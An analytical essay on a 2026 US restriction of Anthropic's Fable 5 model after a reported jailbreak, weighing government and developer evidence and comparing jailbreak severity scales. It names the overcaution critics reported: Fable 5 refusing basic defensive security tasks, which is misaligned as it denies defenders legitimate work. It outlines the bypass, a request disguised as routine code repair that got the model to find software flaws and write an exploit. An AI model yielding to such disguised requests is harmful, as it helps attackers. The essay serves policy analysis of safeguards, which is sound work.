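The Commerce Department allowed some access to Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

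That order makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the models, since the government could vet a short list of companies but not the public. The letter says the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a model ends up with the wrong users. It credits Anthropic with "significant progress", but the passages reporters have quoted don't describe a test of the safeguards.

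Fable 5 needed more approvals. On 27 June a source told Axios that other agencies had judged the model safe to return but that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree (Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026)). Both presumably agreed within three days. It isn't known whether the NSA tested the new classifier first, or what would have led it to refuse.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. His announcement again referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", this time by BIS, and said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The announcement included no test results. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the department.

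Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, which saw the letter of 30 June, write that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. These conditions concern the company's conduct, and in the passages Reuters quoted, Lutnick set no standard for the safeguards themselves, such as a maximum success rate for the reported technique.

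Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, starting with its own services, with the cloud platforms to follow. By then, a group of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, but the company was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

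## How government findings are weighed against the developer's evidence

Two competent testers can study the same jailbreak and reach opposite conclusions because they may be answering different questions. One may be testing whether someone can get past the safeguard, and the other whether doing so helps an attacker. In the invented example with 40 hacking tasks, the first tester would correctly report that the bypass raised the model's score from 0 to 12, and the second would correctly report that it added only one task to what a free model could already do.

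This is roughly what happened in June 2026, so neither side could have won the argument by repeating its own tests. A government has to decide which question should determine its response, and each has serious arguments in its favor.

### The case for acting on any bypass

No official published the argument in full, but their remarks amount to four premises:

1. The model has dangerous abilities, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them.
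2. Someone has got past the safeguards.
3. The same weakness may open up more than that person obtained.
4. Waiting to find out could cost more than taking the model offline.

Anthropic itself supplied good evidence that the hidden abilities are dangerous. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was better than any other model, and nearly all human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. The security experts who signed the open letter against the restriction disagreed. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that such models "are not uniquely good" at this work and that AI had been producing working exploits at superhuman levels since 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox test, in which the model succeeded nearly ten times as often as Opus 4.8. But a comparison with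 Opus 4.8 can't rule out that an OpenAI model is just as good.

Someone did get past the safeguards, but the seriousness of that depends on what they reached. Anthropic placed Amazon's result in its safety margin, an area the safeguards block even though it is well short of the danger they are meant to prevent. Officials could reply that the exploit demonstration came closer to that danger.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the weakness extends further. This can happen, since UK AISI's testers extended their own, separate jailbreak from single answers to parts of longer attacks. But they were experts, and they started from a technique that already got the model to answer questions about attacks. Amazon's technique worked because the request looked like routine maintenance, so it may fail on tasks that don't, such as breaking into a company's network. Almost any bypass might extend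 further, so that possibility justifies action only if there is reason to think it is reasonably likely.

The decision to withdraw a model or wait is partly a matter of arithmetic. Withdrawal is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, where p is the daily probability of a serious attack that would happen only if the model stayed online, H is the harm the attack would do, and C is the daily cost of keeping the model offline. If, for illustration, an attack would do $10 billion of damage and each day offline costs users and defenders $20 million, withdrawal is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.2% a day. That risk seems high for a technique that had produced minor results, but it wasn't an absurd estimate on the first day, when officials knew little.

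The estimate should change quickly as testers learn more, so the argument supports a pause of a few days for a specific test much better than an open-ended one. Fable 5, however, was offline for more than two weeks. CNAS lists three less drastic responses than withdrawal: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, and limiting access to users who have verified their identity. It adds that a government can help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if the jailbreak turned out to be minor.

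### The case for acting only on capability gain

The opposing argument is that a restriction is justified only if it prevents harm. It prevents no harm if attackers can get the same help from tools that the government can't withdraw, and it takes a useful tool away from defenders. Every model has jailbreaks, so a government that acted on all of them would leave no models on sale. On this view, a government should act only when a bypass gives attackers something new.

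A government might also restrict a model to make other developers more careful, which could prevent harm later. If that is the aim, it should judge how thoroughly the developer tested its safeguards. A single minor bypass is poor evidence of carelessness, because even the best-defended models have minor bypasses.

The claim that attackers could get the same help elsewhere depends on which other tools are counted. If every developer may compare its model with its rivals' products, they could all leak the same dangerous ability, and each could truthfully say that its own leak added nothing. A fairer comparison would include only tools that the government can't restrict, mainly open-weight and foreign models. This objection only slightly weakens Anthropic's case, because its list included the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It would matter much more if the only matching models were American products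 that officials could also restrict.

A weaker model may produce the same result more slowly or less reliably. If Fable 5 found a flaw on the first try and the weaker model needed 50 tries, with a human sorting through the false alarms, the bypass would still save an attacker a lot of work. Anthropic hasn't published the number of tries, so it isn't clear how much of this advantage Fable 5 had.

Moussouris argued that the restriction hurt defenders without slowing attackers. But CyberScoop reports that the open letter's signatories also complained about Fable 5's oversensitive safeguards, which security workers had joked about on launch day because the model refused basic defensive tasks. If it did refuse such tasks, defenders can't have lost much when it went offline. They probably lost more from the restriction on Mythos 5, which Anthropic's partners were using for defence with fewer safeguards.

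The argument's most serious weakness is that finding no gain on the tasks tested doesn't rule out a gain on harder ones.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

One proposal from June 2026 was to test the reported bypass on real software containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would use the bypass on Fable 5 to look for it, while others made the same attempt with the two weaker models. If only Fable 5 succeeded, the bypass would have given access to abilities that attackers couldn't get from the weaker models.

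Even a small experiment could narrow the disagreement. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the bypass unlocks Mythos-level abilities, and an Anthropic engineer puts it at 10%. They agree that if it does, it should succeed on about 30% of tasks that require those abilities. The tester tries ten such tasks and fails on all ten. If the bypass did unlock those abilities, the chance of ten failures would be 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. By Bayes' rule, the official's estimate should fall from 50% to about 2.7%, and the engineer's from 10% to about 0.3%. But a few successes that the weaker models couldn't match would show that the official was right to worry.

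Ten failures wouldn't show that an improved version of the technique would also fail, so the tester should also try variants. The experiment also needs flaws that are still secret, because published ones may be in the model's training data. Anthropic and its partners would have to supply these flaws, preferably ones for which the software's maintainers already had a fix ready. Government staff would have to choose among them and run the test, since officials could otherwise suspect Anthropic of picking tasks on which the bypass was bound to fail.

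Neither side has published an experiment like this. The NSA may have run one, but if the result supported officials, it isn't clear why they didn't release at least an outline of it.

### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

In the talks after the withdrawal, officials reportedly went further and demanded guardrails that nobody could get around. Security experts answered that no model can meet that standard. The security newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, describes a mathematical proof published that same month by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any sufficiently rich system of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev extended them to AI guardrails and proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible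 prompt, which made the reported demand impossible to meet.

The proof shows that a bypass exists, but not how hard it is to find or what it would let a user do. A safeguard that took a skilled team ten years to break would still fail the officials' standard, although it would protect the public very well. Anthropic also says that full robustness is probably impossible. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the proof and UK AISI's record of breaking every system it tested support the claim.

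If safeguards always fail eventually, officials could more reasonably demand that only vetted users have models with abilities too dangerous to release with safeguards alone. The Commerce Department did roughly this with Mythos 5 when it let a list of approved organisations use it again. Extending this policy to every model as capable as Fable 5 would be consistent, but the public would also lose the models' harmless uses, and the protection would last only until open-weight models became as capable.

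Anthropic didn't object in principle to the government blocking a release, but the two sides disagreed about what safety standards a model should have to meet. On 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay arguing that the release of a leading model "should be blocked or reversed" if it didn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

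A standard that developers can meet would have to allow for some jailbreaks. It could set a minimum cost or number of expert hours for finding a serious one, or it could require particular defences. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" made up entirely of defences that some developers already use in their products. Developers couldn't call such a standard impossible to meet, but it would be only as good as current industry practice, which may be too weak for a more capable model.

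The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, even though, by the company's account, the classifier still let it through in up to 1% of cases.

### Two scales for severity

A government that won't act on every bypass needs a way to tell serious ones from minor ones. CNAS proposed a scale on 26 June. A few days later, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

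| | CNAS | Anthropic and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Any | Cybersecurity only |
| How much the same technique unlocks | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth: from a single vulnerability to many kinds of attack |
| What an attacker gains | Unlocks: from minor or already available help to severe harm otherwise out of reach | Capability gain: from nothing new to expert-level help with severe consequences |
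| How long the model keeps helping | Depth: one answer, a longer conversation, or a long task as an agent | No separate axis |
| How much work an attack still takes | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization |
| Who can get hold of the technique | Diffusion: from one skilled team to anyone who can copy a published prompt | Discoverability: from secret specialist work to public knowledge |
| Result | A judgement, with no formula | A level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 |

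CNAS's depth axis is useful because a capable model can do the most damage in long agent tasks. Anthropic's scale covers depth only indirectly, through what the attacker gains and how much work remains. Its ease-of-weaponization axis reflects that a public jailbreak may still take a lot of skill to use, which CNAS largely misses.

Assessors using Anthropic's scale add the scores from the different axes, and the total determines the level (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic describes the levels as roughly logarithmic, with each several times more serious than the one below. If the scores on each axis are roughly logarithmic too, adding them amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. Multiplying fits the expected harm from a jailbreak, which is closer to a product, the harm per attack times the number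 of attacks.

A logarithmic scale can't represent zero, so a jailbreak that provides no capability gain isn't scored further and is rated CJS-0, or "informational", however broad or well known it is. For any other jailbreak, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has led to the discovery of a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. It is unclear whether they can raise a CJS-0.

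The score for capability gain falls as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before then, the gain would have been large. Today the same output from the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of current danger, but it also lets a developer get rid of a serious rating by waiting for its rivals to catch up. A report should therefore keep the original score and its date.

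### Scoring the June bypass

The scores below are estimates based mainly on Moussouris's description of Amazon's report and on Anthropic's tests of weaker models. Officials described a much more serious bypass but have published nothing that would allow anyone to score it.

| Axis | Public evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS: universality | One kind of request, code repair, used on several pieces of software | Low |
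| CNAS: depth | Several manual steps, but no known long agent task | Low to medium |
| CNAS: unlocks | Known or planted flaws and one exploit, all within reach of weaker models | Low, but untested on harder flaws |
| CNAS: diffusion | A request that programmers make every day, described in public within days | High |
| CJS: capability gain | The same results from weaker models | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are sound |
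| CJS: breadth | Several vulnerabilities found, one exploit written | Above zero for finding flaws, zero for exploits |
| CJS: ease of weaponization | A simple request followed by manual work of unknown length | Can't be scored |
| CJS: discoverability | As for diffusion | High |

On Anthropic's scale the bypass is therefore CJS-0, and the other three scores don't count. On CNAS's scale it is a mostly minor jailbreak that is very easy to copy. CNAS doesn't say which response fits that combination, but cutting off all public access, the strongest jailbreak response it lists, would be hard to justify.

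The CJS-0 severity rating is sensitive to small disagreements about the comparison with weaker models. If a tester showed that the bypass helped even slightly with flaws that other tools can't find, the capability gain would rise above zero and the high score for discoverability would also count. The rating might then rise by more than one level.

Anthropic also designed this scale after the dispute, and chose the criterion on which its own case was strongest as the one that can end the scoring. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to decide how the scale works, though it doesn't make the scale wrong, since CNAS uses a similar criterion and Amazon, which found the bypass, is one of the partners.

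UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably rate higher than Amazon's on breadth and depth. It would probably rate much lower on diffusion because the institute kept the details private. Without a comparison with weaker models, nobody outside the institute and Anthropic can estimate the jailbreak's capability gain.

### Later versions and government use

The second scale seems to have a successor. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The proposal comes from a wider group of companies than the July draft did, but it would still rate those companies' own models.

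No government has said publicly that it uses either CNAS's scale or the industry's. OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards, runs a different project called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The project's founding members include government staff from NIST and the NSA, as well as people from Anthropic, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a founding member. The system covers many kinds of AI flaw, including corrupted training data, so it would need more detail to be useful for jailbreaks.

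The US government has reason to be cautious about severity scores. The software industry has long rated bugs from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and federal agencies used to set repair deadlines by those scores. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has now replaced those deadlines with a method based on decision trees. Resilient Cyber explains that a CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a bug or whether the affected system is exposed to attack.

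Both jailbreak scales measure what an attacker could do with a jailbreak, but not whether criminals are already using it. Evidence that they are should make a government act faster, whatever the score. The danger also depends on what the model is connected to. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

### Whose evidence deserves more trust

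A developer's unsupported statement that a jailbreak is minor is weak evidence, because the developer would probably say so either way. Suppose a company calls 95% of minor jailbreaks minor, but also 80% of serious ones. Its statement then multiplies the odds that the jailbreak is minor by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The same reasoning applies to officials who call a jailbreak serious after they have restricted the model.

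Developers have often judged reports about their own products. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager who has reported jailbreaks himself, wrote in AI Frontiers that developers have an incentive to understate severity and often grade reports by criteria that outsiders can't see. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to findings but dispute how serious they are. His organisation tests models for developers, so he knows the process well, but he also benefits if outside testers gain influence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, and may well have been right, but it was judging a claim about its own model.

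Specific claims that others can check deserve more weight than general assurances. For example, Anthropic named eight models that it said reproduced the exploit, and Amazon could check that list and expose a false claim. If, for illustration, Anthropic would publish such a list in 50% of cases where it was true and only 5% of cases where it was false, its publication would multiply the odds that it is true by ten.

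Officials had less money at stake, but their motives weren't purely technical either. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some restrictions on AI exports, told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" and had been willing to weaken other export controls that protect national security. As a member of the opposing party, Warner has a political interest in criticizing the administration. But the administration took no action against OpenAI's Daybreak model, which CyberScoop describes as having similar abilities to find and repair flaws. That could mean officials were treating Anthropic unfairly, or only that nobody had reported a bypass of Daybreak.

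Political hostility doesn't make a test result false. If the NSA had published how many times it tried the bypass and on which tasks, outsiders could have judged the result without trusting anyone's motives. Instead they have only an official's remark that the agency felt it had "proof". Secrecy is sometimes necessary, but people who can't repeat a test, or even read a summary of it, have to rely on the tester's reputation. CAISI could have built such a reputation by publishing its results, but officials told it to stop publishing them.

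Anthropic was selective too. It might have persuaded more people if it had sent Amazon's report to a critic as well as to Moussouris.

A gap in the government's account also makes it easy to overstate what the government found. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic had claimed only that CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

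Anthropic's evidence about what Amazon's output added to existing tools is better than the government's. This is because it is specific, an expert who read the report agreed with it, and nobody with the report has publicly contradicted it. Neither side has published enough to deserve much trust on whether the bypass could have reached more dangerous abilities. FAR.AI's July test supports Anthropic's general claim to have strong safeguards, but it came after the repair, so it can't show how strong the safeguards were when officials acted.

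A body independent of both sides could grade such reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. It would assess each jailbreak by a common standard, notify the affected companies and governments at the same time, and publish statistics after the companies had time to fix it. Until such a body exists, they want developers to let an independent expert hear appeals against the developers' grades. In the Fable 5 case, an appeal could have tested Anthropic's claim within days if Amazon and the government had been willing to share their evidence.

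### Anthropic's hold on new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had found the classifiers fell short of what more capable models require. The pause pushed back some launches, which a simple theory of commercial interest wouldn't predict. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

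Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a time, and publicly admitted a weakness it could have kept quiet, which is some evidence that a developer will act on unwelcome results from its own tests. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. With that record, the company might have deserved more of a hearing in June, when it said that a bypass was minor.

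But the hold may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), so it could afford to wait. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. The essay covered several decisions and proposals, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the hold itself, but it does suggest that they didn't expect caution to do the company much harm.

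Anthropic was also under pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. The company had also learned in June how damaging it is when a government takes a model offline. Holding back a model whose classifiers aren't ready may do the company less harm than risking another withdrawal. If so, the hold is evidence that outside pressure works, and weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do without it.

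Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances compel its actions in ways that aren't obvious.

The launch hold is weaker evidence of how a developer will treat a flaw in a product already on sale. A late launch takes nothing away from customers, but a withdrawal interrupts their work and may send them to a rival. Officials say that in June Anthropic wouldn't commit to taking Fable 5 offline. A company could be sincerely cautious about releasing new models and still be too slow to withdraw one already on sale.

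Anthropic hasn't published how well its classifiers performed or what result would end the hold, so outsiders can't tell whether it set a demanding standard or found an embarrassing gap. The company has given METR, Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio what it calls "employee-like access". Their evaluators might be able to check the results, but it isn't known whether they have. Amodei's essay also calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Under such a law, Anthropic would no longer be the only judge of whether its classifiers were good enough to end the hold.
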